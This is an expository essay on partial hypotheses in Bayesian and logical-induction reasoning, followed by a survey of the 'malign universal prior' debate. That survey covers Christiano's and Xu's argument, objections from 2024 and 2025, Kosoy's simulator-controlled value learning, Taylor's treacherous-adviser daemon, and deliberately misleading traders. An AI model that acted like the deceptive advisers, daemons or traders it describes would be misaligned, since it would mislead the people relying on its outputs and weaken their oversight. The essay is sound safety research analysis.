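Garrabrant gave a simple example in the discussion under cousin_it's LessWrong post *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)* (2018). In it, every even-numbered bit of a sequence is 1, and no algorithm can compute the odd-numbered bits. A reasoner ought to learn the even bits and treat the odd ones as coin flips.

Suppose we add a model that predicts every odd bit correctly. Its rivals give each odd bit a probability of 1/2, so its weight relative to theirs doubles with each one. If it gives an even bit a 90% chance of being 0 and the bit is 1, its relative weight falls by a factor of ten. Four more odd bits multiply that weight by 16, which more than makes up for the mistake. If the model makes the same mistake at every tenth even bit, its relative weight still grows about a hundredfold between mistakes. The reasoner comes to rely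 on it almost completely and expects a 0 at each of those even bits.

cousin_it's version takes any prior P and sets each odd bit to the value that is less likely under P. Let H be a model that predicts all the odd bits correctly but treats the even bits as coin flips. The reasoner starts with half its weight on P and half on H.

Suppose P is certain that the even bits are 1 and gives each odd bit that occurs a probability of 0.4. For each pair of bits, the two probabilities are

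P: 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

H: 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

The weight of P relative to H therefore shrinks by a fifth with each pair. P has half the total weight at the start, about 10% after ten pairs and about one part in 70,000 after fifty. The reasoner's probability that the next even bit is 1 falls from 64% to almost exactly 50%, although every even bit so far has been 1.

The best case for P is when it gives every odd bit a probability of exactly 1/2. P and H then have equal weight after each pair, but P has only 1/3 of the weight just before each even bit, because H has just predicted an odd bit correctly. The probability of a 1 is then

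1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3,

and it never gets any higher, whatever P is.

The Bayesian loss bound still holds, so the reasoner's total log loss is at most one bit more than H's. But H loses a bit at every even position, so the reasoner can do nearly as well as H without ever learning the pattern.

The odd bits don't have to be chosen adversarially. cousin_it also described a reasoner with two equally weighted models. In one, the even bits are 0 and the odd bits are coin flips, and the other is the reverse. If every bit is 0, the weight of the first model alternates between 1/2 and 1/3 forever. Each model correctly describes half the bits, but the exact model, "always 0", isn't one of the two.

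### Betting on the even bits alone

A trader in a logical induction market doesn't have to bet on the odd bits. If the price of "the next even bit is 1" stays at 67 cents, a trader that spends all its money on shares turns each dollar into about $1.50 on each even bit. Starting with $1, it has about $58 after ten even bits and more than $600 million after fifty. No trader can exploit a logical inductor's prices like this, so the price must tend to $1, however bad the prices for the odd bits are.

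The explicit limits on traders' winnings apply here too. If trader 20 has a budget of $1, bets this way, and sees each result before the next bet, then after this trader joins, the price of a 1 at the even positions can be two-thirds of a dollar or less only about 38 times.

Something similar is possible with Bayesian weights. Let E be a partial model that predicts a 1 at every even position and abstains at the odd ones. Whenever E abstains, the reasoner treats it as having made the same forecast as the reasoner's own. E's weight then stays the same at odd positions and can only rise at even ones. If E and H start with half the weight each, the reasoner gives successive even bits probabilities of

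3/4, 5/6, 9/10, 17/18, ...

of being 1, and it can use H to predict the odd bits. Researchers in online learning call models like E "sleeping experts", as Kosoy (2017) mentions in *Forecasting using incomplete models*.

If E starts with weight w, its weight never falls below w while its predictions are right, and the reasoner's total log loss on the even bits is at most log2(1/w). The probability that the even bits are 1 forever also stays at w or above. A partial model can therefore have constant probability in the same sense as an exact model, even when the reasoner has no exact model of the whole sequence.

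### Whether the prior is to blame

cousin_it saw the example as a complaint against Bayes in general, not just against Solomonoff's prior, and was reluctant to accept it for that reason. He thought that any good method should be at least approximately Bayesian. Garrabrant answered that it counts against Bayesian updating only when the real world has probability zero in the prior.

The prior might seem to be at fault, because we could add a model that takes the odd bits from H and always predicts a 1 at the even positions. This model is exact, so it would soon have nearly all the weight. The universal prior includes such models automatically, since any program that predicts the odd bits has a slightly longer version that prints 1s in between.

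Garrabrant had already argued that if Solomonoff's method handles such cases, it does so because the list of programs contains the right combinations, not because of how Bayes' rule weighs them. Adding one powerful model without its variants can ruin the result. In a logical induction market, by contrast, the trader that bets on even bits keeps its protection no matter which other traders join.

The number of whole models is a serious difficulty for a reasoner with limited computing power. Suppose its observations have 20 separate parts, with ten possible rules for each. There are only 200 partial models, but 10^20 whole models. A Bayesian who knows in advance how to divide the observations can avoid the problem by keeping 20 small mixtures, one for each part. Partial models are more useful when the reasoner doesn't know which parts will have simple rules.

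The sleeping-expert method also narrows the disagreement, because E becomes a whole model if we fill in its missing forecasts with the reasoner's own. The result is a Bayesian mixture, though people don't usually choose a prior that includes a model referring to the mixture's own predictions.

### What the universal prior learns

cousin_it had originally claimed that the universal prior would quickly learn every computable regularity. He retracted this after Kosoy pointed out that nobody had proved it. She mentioned a narrower result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*. If a program can predict certain bits of a sequence from the earlier ones, the universal mixture eventually gives those bits probabilities close to 1, even if the other bits follow no computable rule.

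The result requires normalisation, which means dividing the mixture's probabilities for a 0 and a 1 by their sum. That sum can be less than 1 because some programs stop printing. Lattimore and colleagues found that without normalisation, the probability of the correct bit can fail to approach 1 even when every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it. Their proof of the positive result relies on a theorem that other mathematicians told them about privately.

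Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, prove convergence in another way and study its speed. They measure the error at each predictable bit by the probability that the mixture gives to the wrong value. The total error has a fixed limit when a program generates the whole sequence, but not always when the pattern covers only selected bits. Even when all the even bits are 0, there are sequences of length N whose total error on those bits is at least proportional to

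log N / (log log N)².

This grows extremely slowly, so it matters little for any practical number of observations. But Bauwens and Kuznetsov also show that a mixture can avoid the growth by taking the odd bits as given and assigning probabilities only to the even ones. Its total error then has a fixed limit, which depends on the length of the program for the even bits and not on the complexity of the odd bits. The universal prior can learn the pattern without partial models, but someone who knows which bits to predict can get a better guarantee.

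### The honest speaker

Demski made a different argument for partial hypotheses in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020). Evidence is filtered when someone chooses which truths to reveal. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host then opens another, say door 3, that he knows hides a goat. If the contestant considers only that door 3 hides a goat, the two remaining doors seem equally likely to hide the prize. If the contestant also considers how the host chose door 3, the door that neither of them picked has a 2/3 probability of hiding the prize. The usual Bayesian advice is therefore to update on the fact that the speaker said X, and not just on X.

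Demski argues that a computable reasoner can't always follow this advice, even if the speaker is simple enough to predict. He considers a Bayesian listener who hears a series of statements, and says that the listener can't meet all four of these conditions:

- For any set of statements that a program can list, the listener gives some probability to the speaker listing that set.
- The listener is certain of X if the speaker claims X.
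- The probabilities of X and "not X" never add up to more than 1.
- An algorithm can compute all the listener's probabilities.

Suppose the speaker starts listing the theorems of Peano arithmetic. The listener gave some probability at the start to the hypothesis that the speaker would list them all, and each new theorem counts against rival hypotheses. Eventually, the listener is, say, 60% sure that the speaker will list every theorem. Because it trusts the speaker, it must give every theorem, including those it hasn't heard, a probability of at least 60%, and every sentence that arithmetic refutes a probability of at most 40%. An algorithm that computed these probabilities could separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, and no algorithm can do that.

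Demski calls the result a "Theorem(/Conjecture)" and only sketches the proof. He notes that the first condition may need to be stronger, so that the listener gives positive probability to one particular order of theorems. A reader suggested that a prior favouring short programs would meet this requirement.

The hypothesis about the speaker may be quick to run. A slow theorem prover might repeat "1 = 1" for a long time between new theorems, and the listener could predict its statements one at a time. But a Bayesian who accepts a hypothesis must also accept everything it implies, including statements the speaker won't make for a billion years. Eisenstat's prior, which resists trolls, avoids the problem by never learning laws of this kind.

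Demski concludes that a reasoner that puts its full computing power into prediction must have partial hypotheses. A partial hypothesis could predict the speaker's next statement without assigning probabilities to every sentence the speaker might eventually claim. The proof shows only that the listener must give up at least one of the four conditions, so a Bayesian could instead choose to consider fewer kinds of speaker.

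According to one reply to *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, the difficulty comes from assuming that the speaker is honest in everything they will ever say. In its example, a learner, Alice, hears questions and answers from Carol and must answer questions from Bob. Alice can't use the claim that Carol will always be right, but she could learn that the correct answers to Bob's questions match anything Carol says up to 1,000 steps later. Alice doesn't need a model of Bob to learn this, so the hypothesis can be partial.

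Demski liked the example but found it unsatisfying that Alice couldn't consider that Carol might be perfectly honest. Partial models can also be hard to combine. Alice might learn that Bob and Carol always agree on the same question, and also learn to simulate Carol. Together, these imply the answer to any question from Bob that Carol will ever discuss, but Alice could have to run the simulation for an impractically long time to find it.

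### Hypotheses as sets of distributions

Kosoy's incomplete models give partial hypotheses a precise form. An ordinary hypothesis is a single probability distribution over all possible sequences of observations. An incomplete model is a set of distributions, and it is true if the actual distribution belongs to the set. For example, the hypothesis that every even bit is 1 is the set of all distributions that make those bits 1, with no restriction on the odd bits. Each set must be convex, which means that it contains every mixture of any two of its members.

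An incomplete model can make a partial prediction about every observation, rather than choosing which positions to predict as a sleeping expert does. It could predict that each observation is odd without assigning probabilities to the different odd numbers. Another of Kosoy's examples is a sensor with three possible readings that gives a random reading 30% of the time. The model specifies only that each reading always has a probability of at least 0.1.

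Kosoy proves that, for any countable set of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose predictions converge to every true model in the set. The convergence holds even if an adversary controls everything the true models leave open and can respond to the forecasts. The proof uses dominant forecasting and gives each incomplete model gamblers whose bets are favourable if the model is true.

This guarantee is weaker than the Bayesian one for an exact model. For the even bits, it ensures that the forecaster becomes almost certain that the pattern will hold over any fixed stretch ahead, such as the next thousand bits, but it doesn't ensure a positive probability that the pattern will hold forever. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence and doesn't account for the amount of computation required.

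Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, uses such sets to make decisions. The reasoner gives each set a prior weight and judges an action by its worst expected result within each set. Suppose a set includes every probability of rain between 0.3 and 0.45. A ticket that pays $1 if it rains is then worth 30 cents, and one that pays $1 if it stays dry is worth 55 cents. Together the tickets are certain to pay $1, but their separate values add up to only 85 cents. The 15-cent gap is due to the width of the range. The drawback of this method is that a very broad set guarantees very little about the result of an action.

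In 2021, the host of the podcast AXRP asked Kosoy why a reasoner shouldn't just average over all the distributions in a set. She answered that an average would again make definite predictions about the bits that the hypothesis was supposed to leave open. A reasoner can also use only distributions that it can compute, so a Bayesian gives probability 1 to the claim that the whole world is simple enough to compute, which may be false. With sets, the reasoner can assume that only some parts of the world are simple.

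Updating a set of distributions is harder than updating a single one. If the reasoner updates each distribution separately, it may no longer want to follow the plan it made beforehand. Kosoy and Appel had to replace simple sets with more general mathematical objects to avoid this.

Kosoy has also suggested a kind of partial hypothesis which states only that some part of the environment behaves like a given program. The agent has a computer and can choose which programs to run and for how long. For example, it might learn that a device displays the outputs of a short but slow program for π. When it has spare computing time, it could compare this program with the Chudnovsky program, find that their outputs keep matching, and use the faster one to predict the device. The evidence that the two programs always agree comes from these comparisons, so poor predictions about the rest of the environment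 don't count against it. Kosoy offered this as a rough idea without working out the details.

### What would settle the dispute

A fair comparison would give both kinds of reasoner the same computing time and count how many mistakes each makes before it learns a simple pattern in a complicated environment. No result described here makes this comparison. The even-bits example shows that some lists of whole models fail, but a better list can fix the failure. Kosoy's theorem covers many more kinds of pattern but gives no upper limit on how long the forecaster takes to learn them.

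Answering a question that Bauwens and Kuznetsov leave open would help decide between whole and partial models. Their upper bounds on the universal prior's errors grow exponentially with the length of the program that describes the pattern, and they don't know whether this growth is necessary. For rules that classify each input separately within a fixed time limit, they prove a bound on a similar measure of error that grows much more slowly. If the same were true of all computable patterns, a prior over whole sequences would lose little by modelling everything. If the exponential growth is unavoidable, the case for partial models becomes much stronger, but someone would still have to show that the difference remains for reasoners that can actually run their models.

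A convincing practical example would also help. Demski admitted that the usual Bayesian treatment of filtered evidence still seemed compelling in practice, and that he had no realistic example, analogous to the Monty Hall problem, where that treatment fails. He suspected a good example would involve a pattern with strong evidence but no known explanation.

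## Whether matching past outputs earns trust about the next one

For any rule that matches the outputs so far, infinitely many others also match them but give different outputs later. The past outputs give a reasoner no grounds for choosing among these rules, so a Bayesian's confidence in a prediction of the next output depends partly on the rules' prior probabilities.

Some researchers think a preference for short programs is enough to justify trusting a model's next output when its past outputs match the record. Others worry that a model may match the record because someone chose its outputs to mislead the reasoner later.

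### Models that match and then depart

Let m be the rule "always 1" for the Goldbach checker, and let m_N be the rule that prints 1 before position N and 0 from then on. A program for m_N must contain a program for m, an instruction to switch, and a description of N. A typical N takes about log2 N bits to describe, or about 100 bits if N has 30 digits. But 10^30 takes only a few bits, because "10^30" is a complete description.

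Suppose the instruction to switch takes 10 bits and the description of 10^30 takes 15. Under the universal prior, the rule that departs at 10^30 has 2^-25 of the weight of m, or about one part in 34 million. A rule that departs at a typical 30-digit number has 2^-110, or about one part in 10^33. Observing more 1s doesn't change these ratios until position N.

A long record of matches rules out every rule that would already have departed, along with rules that predicted the outputs badly. But the low risk at position N comes from the prior, which makes a departure at any particular position improbable.

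Positions with short descriptions are also rare. There are only 1,023 strings of fewer than 10 bits, so at most 1,023 of the first million positions have descriptions that short.

Which program is shorter depends on the language. In a language that has m_N as a basic instruction, m is longer because it needs extra code to cancel the switch. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point in 1955 with the invented word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. Someone who grew up using "grue" would find "green" more complicated.

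### What the loss bound leaves open

The log-loss bound counts every output equally. Once m has half the weight, the reasoner can lose at most one more bit in total. That loss matters little to someone who makes a thousand small bets and learns the result of each before making the next, but someone who uses a single output to make an irreversible decision may incur all of it on that output.

A rule like m_N would go wrong at the decision only by coincidence, because nothing connects it with position N. The bound is much less reassuring if someone has arranged for a model to go wrong when an error matters most.

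### The argument that the universal prior is malign

Paul Christiano, who later wrote about heuristic arguments, raised this possibility in *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011), which discusses attempts to define a person mathematically using the simplest program that reproduces a record of their behaviour. Such a program might simulate a whole universe without specifically describing the person. If a more powerful civilization is simulating the person, it can control how the record continues.

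In 2016, Christiano extended the argument to the universal prior, and Mark Xu expanded it in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). "Malign" here means that the prior gives a lot of weight to programs whose outputs someone has chosen in order to influence the people who use it. The argument has five premises:

- Some short programs simulate universes where intelligent life develops. The universal prior ignores running time, so it doesn't matter that these programs are extremely slow.
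- Some of the inhabitants care about other universes, and work out that people there may use the universal prior to make important decisions.
- A program needs an output rule that turns events in its simulated universe into a string of bits, and the inhabitants can control what some short output rules would read.
- They use this control to reproduce the data that a decision maker has seen, and then continue the string in a way that serves their own goals.
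- Together, programs of this kind have more weight than an honest model of the data.

The last premise could hold even though simulating a universe takes many bits, because an honest model of what a camera records also has to simulate a universe, our own, and then locate the camera within it. The inhabitants of the other universe reproduce only data that someone is using to decide something important. If just one in a quadrillion equally simple locations has a sensor producing such data, ignoring the rest saves about 50 bits. The inhabitants don't need to be very determined either. Christiano retold the argument as a story in the discussion *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, where he points out that a civilization with only a 1% probability of making the attempt loses just seven bits.

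The premise is much weaker for a computation with a short exact model. In Christiano's story, the laws of physics fit on a 22-state Turing machine (a simple abstract computer). If the machine uses two symbols, describing it takes almost 300 bits, and the output rule takes more. If "always 1" takes 20 bits, it has at least 2^260 times the weight of that program, so the inhabitants can't compete with "always 1". The argument is a more serious problem for a reasoner that predicts the physical world, where every accurate model is long.

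### Can anyone inside a program control its output?

A critic in the same discussion objected that the inhabitants have no way to discover their program's output rule. Suppose 80 of the machine's instructions could each write a 0, write a 1 or write nothing. That gives 3^80 possible rules, so a guess has about a 1 in 2^127 chance of being right. Intelligence doesn't help, because nothing the inhabitants can observe depends on the rule.

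Christiano answered that the inhabitants don't have to pick just one output rule. Most rules produce garbage, so they can ignore those and try to influence many of the others at once. They might arrange matter in patterns the size of stars or produce collisions at energies that never occur naturally. He also pointed out that the honest model needs a complicated output rule. If our physics were a grid of cells that switch on and off, reading a hard drive would mean tracking the magnetization of a tiny moving object across a huge number of cells. So the comparison could favour the inhabitants, but neither Christiano nor his critic calculated either side of it.

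Another critic used the loss bound to argue that, if the world is computable, a Solomonoff predictor eventually does as well as the best program, so malign programs can't keep influencing it without losing their weight. Christiano replied that malign programs could behave perfectly until an important decision on which the reasoner gets no feedback. But he agreed that the problem is unlikely to matter much in realistic cases, because a reasoner that has to rely on hypotheses much smarter than itself is already using its computing power badly.

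### Objections from 2024 and 2025

The universal prior is uncomputable, and nostalgebraist (2024) argues in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* that this undermines the whole scheme. The inhabitants could influence the ideal prior, but they can't predict it, because they live in a computable universe and can't simulate anyone who uses it. They can simulate people who use a practical approximation, but that would favour fast programs. It would give very little weight to a program that has to simulate billions of irrelevant galaxies before it outputs anything, so the inhabitants couldn't influence it.

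One reply compared the inhabitants to one of ten experts advising a government, who can guess how officials decide whom to trust and exploit this without building a copy of the government. nostalgebraist answered that a small error in an approximation can change the result completely. For example, a simple theory of air flow that leaves out the thin layer next to a wing gets the forces on the wing badly wrong. This objection seems strong against programs that simulate whole universes, but weaker against models that predict by abstract reasoning, as the expert does.

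David Matolcsi goes further in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), arguing that the problem doesn't depend on Solomonoff's prior. In his example, people ask an honest and very capable AI whether their president will approve, ten years from now, of a decision to go to war with aliens. The AI concludes that simulations of such moments probably outnumber real ones, then works out what the simulators would want and predicts that the president will approve of surrender.

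Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was to ask for a probability. A decision in the real world affects far more than the same decision in a brief simulation, so people should weight each possibility by how much their decision would affect if it were true. He thinks he may well be in a simulation, but he would still bet as if he weren't. This is good advice for making decisions, but it doesn't tell a reasoner what probability to give the next output.

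Cole Wyeth had been sceptical of Christiano's argument but partly changed his mind in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). Solomonoff's method doesn't assume that something in the universe is computing its predictions, so it is surprising under that method that the data come from a robot's sensor and not from the inside of a star. A universe whose inhabitants target decision makers would explain this.

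Wyeth still doubts that the argument works in practice. The hostile universe would have to be simple, produce life fairly early, contain enormous computing power, and have inhabitants who care about other universes. Important moments with short descriptions also become rare, so a reasoner should eventually learn that nobody will intervene. This may take a long time, because the length of the shortest description grows very slowly.

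One reader of Wyeth's essay suggested avoiding these problems with a computable version of Solomonoff's method, which gives equal weight to all programs up to a fixed length and stops any that run too long. This version has a similar loss bound. A second reader replied that one of those programs might be a predictor with goals of its own, which could wait any length of time before making a false prediction, and offered to pay perhaps $400 for an explanation of how the loss bound rules this out. It doesn't, because a single false prediction can fit within the bound.

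### An AI system that is still learning its goals

Kosoy thinks the problem is worse than Christiano's version suggests. Any realistic AI system has to model an environment too complicated for it to simulate exactly, so it must reason abstractly about what could be producing its observations. If the system finds good reason to think that a distant superintelligence, which she calls Mu, would want to simulate it, it may rationally conclude that it is probably in such a simulation.

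If the system already knows its goals, it can follow Matolcsi's advice and act as if it were outside the simulation, where its choices have greater effects. But if it has to learn its goals by observing people, Mu could arrange the simulation so that the person the system observes is a "muman", who looks human but has Mu's values. The system can't weight the possibilities by how much depends on them, because it is still learning what it ought to value.

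One reader suggested that the system could ignore every hypothesis in which it is simulated. This is difficult because the designers would need a formal definition that picks out exactly those hypotheses.

Kosoy later traced the problem to three conditions: a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the reasoner's own observations, and enough intelligence to work out what simulators would do. A capable reasoner needs the preference for simple explanations, and Kosoy thinks it is dangerous to rely on the reasoner lacking intelligence. She therefore proposes using hypotheses about the physical world as a whole, so that a benign hypothesis would no longer need extra bits to locate the reasoner's sensors. She expects this to remove the malign hypotheses' enormous advantage, but not the hypotheses themselves. Christiano doubts that this change would be enough.

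### Taylor's rocket

Jessica Taylor asks in *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* whether a reasoner with no obvious defect could still face this problem. A daemon is a goal-directed process that arises inside another system. In her example, an agent wants a rocket that can reach Neptune. It can study rockets itself, or simulate an alien civilization and ask for a design. The aliens may provide a working rocket that also carries robots programmed to pursue the aliens' goals. Taylor finds it strange that thinking about how aliens think about rockets could be more useful than thinking about rockets.

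Her formal model replaces the rocket with a string of bits. A hash function scrambles the string, and the design succeeds if the result begins with 100 zeros. A design is treacherous if its own first bit is 1. The agent prefers a successful honest design to a successful treacherous one, and prefers either to an unsuccessful design. The adviser wants the design to be treacherous.

If the hash function has no weakness, finding a successful design takes about 2^100 attempts, or some 40 billion years at a trillion attempts per second, but checking one takes an instant. Taylor assumes the adviser knows two successful designs, one honest and one treacherous, and the agent knows neither. The adviser offers only the treacherous one. The agent can see the first bit and knows the design is treacherous, but it checks that the design works and uses it anyway.

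The adviser's advantage is that it knows a logical fact, that a particular honest string also works. The agent could easily check this if shown the string, but it can't find the string. If the agent could see everything the adviser knew, it would ignore the advice and choose the honest design. Since the agent is running the adviser, it seems that it should be able to see what the adviser knows.

Taylor suggests designing a reasoner that updates on every logical fact computed anywhere inside it. This would fail if simulating agents with different goals were the most efficient way to discover certain facts and the reasoner could not take the facts without also taking the agents' advice. Another participant thought it would probably be possible to extract the information, but that doing so would be slower. Someone may have a program that approximates a calculation in a few steps without understanding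 why it works, and finding out why could take as long as the original calculation.

A model that has matched every output so far is like the adviser if it computes something the reasoner can't. The reasoner can check the model's past answers but has to take the next one on trust.

### What traders know first

Logical inductors have a version of this problem, because a trader can work out a fact and bet on it before the market price reflects it. In *Open problem*, Benson-Tilsen describes the difficulty this causes for an agent that has to plan ahead. Before the agent learns a digit of π, it makes trade-offs between worlds where the digit is odd and worlds where it is even. After it learns the digit, it ignores one group of worlds, so it may disagree with its earlier plan.

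Benson-Tilsen asks for a "thin" logical prior to avoid this. More computing time would make a thin prior more precise without adding logical facts to it. The agent would learn those facts only by explicitly updating on the results of computations. The prior would also have to contain enough information about the consequences of different policies to be useful.

A logical inductor isn't thin. Early on, it gives the nth binary digit of π a probability of about 1/2 of being 1. Much later, this probability is close to 0 or 1, even if nobody has explicitly updated the inductor on the digit, because traders have computed the digit and bet on it. By then, it is too late to ask what the inductor would have believed if the digit had been different.

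A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's proposal worried that some traders may be goal-directed and predict badly on purpose when this would influence the people who use the prices. The logical induction criterion prevents traders from making unlimited gains, but it doesn't prevent them from losing money deliberately. A trader that has earned $1,000 from accurate bets can spend it all on moving one important price in the wrong direction. Traders that know better will bet against it and correct the price, but if there are none, the price may stay wrong until the deductive process publishes the answer.

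The commenter concluded that people shouldn't trust a logical inductor's judgements at any finite time, even after it has had more than enough time to learn everything they know. This is consistent with Garrabrant and colleagues' theorems, which concern the limit.

### Asking when the models disagree

A constant lower bound on an exact model's weight offers some protection if the reasoner can get the correct output from a reliable source, for instance by running the computation in full. Let w be the prior weight of an exact model m. At each step, the reasoner considers every model whose current weight is at least w. If they all predict the same output, it uses that output; otherwise, it gets the correct output from the source.

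The weight of m never falls below w, so m is always among the models considered. Whenever the reasoner doesn't ask, it gives m's answer, which is correct. A malign model can make the reasoner ask by giving a different answer from m, but it can't cause an error.

We can also limit the number of questions if every model makes definite predictions. When two models disagree, at least one is wrong, so the answer refutes a model with at least a fraction w of the remaining weight. After k questions, the original weight of the models not yet refuted is at most (1 − w)^k, which is less than e^(−wk). It can't be less than w, because m is among them. The number of questions is therefore at most

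ln(1/w) / w.

With w = 2^-20, this is about 14.5 million. With w = 2^-1000, it is more than 10^303, so the guarantee is useless unless disagreements are much rarer than the bound allows.

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda used this idea in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022) to design a learner that imitates a person (the demonstrator) whose choices may be partly random. Each model gives a probability to every action the demonstrator might take. The learner considers the models whose weight is above a threshold, and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to act. For example, suppose one model gives 0.7 to turning left and 0.3 to turning right, and another gives 0.6 and 0.4. The learner turns left with probability 0.6, turns right with probability 0.3, and asks with probability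 0.1.

If a true model starts with a weight of 2^-20, then by Ville's inequality the chance that its weight ever falls below 2^-27 is at most 1/128. As long as the weight stays above that threshold, the learner is never more likely to take an action by itself than the demonstrator would be. If the learner asks the demonstrator with probability θ, the total probability of any action, whether the learner or the demonstrator takes it, is at most 1 + θ times what it would be if the demonstrator were always in control.

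Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the learner asks only rarely as time goes on. They also prove an upper bound on the probability that the learner causes an event the demonstrator would almost certainly have avoided. The factors of 1 + θ multiply from step to step, so over a long run the bound is useful only for events that would be extremely improbable with the demonstrator in control.

These guarantees require a true model of the demonstrator on the list, enough computing power to update and run all the models above the threshold, and a demonstrator who can always answer in time. A lower threshold is safer but leads to more questions for the demonstrator. In his exchange with Kosoy, Christiano argued that confidence thresholds fail if malign models have more than 99.9999999% of the weight. To have a billionth of the weight, an honest model would need to be within about 30 bits of them.

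The method works well for the Goldbach checker at moderate inputs, where running the checker reliably settles any disagreement. It can't help with the 10^100th digit of π, because we have no way to check the answer.

### Results that would decide the matter

The risk of an accidental departure is fairly well understood, apart from the choice of language. For deliberate departures, the most useful result would be a mathematical model of the kind that participants in the 2024 discussion asked for. It would specify a predictor that someone could run, then compare the total weight of honest models with that of models whose outputs someone chose in order to mislead. If every practical time limit excludes programs that simulate universes, Christiano's original argument fails for real reasoners. Such a limit wouldn't exclude a fast adviser like Taylor's, so her question needs a separate answer.

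To answer it favourably, someone would have to design a reasoner that learns every logical fact its internal models compute, and show that this takes little extra computation. An unfavourable answer would be a proof that getting some useful facts takes much less computation by consulting an agent with different goals than by any other method. A perfect record would then not be enough to justify trusting such an agent on an important output that nobody could check.
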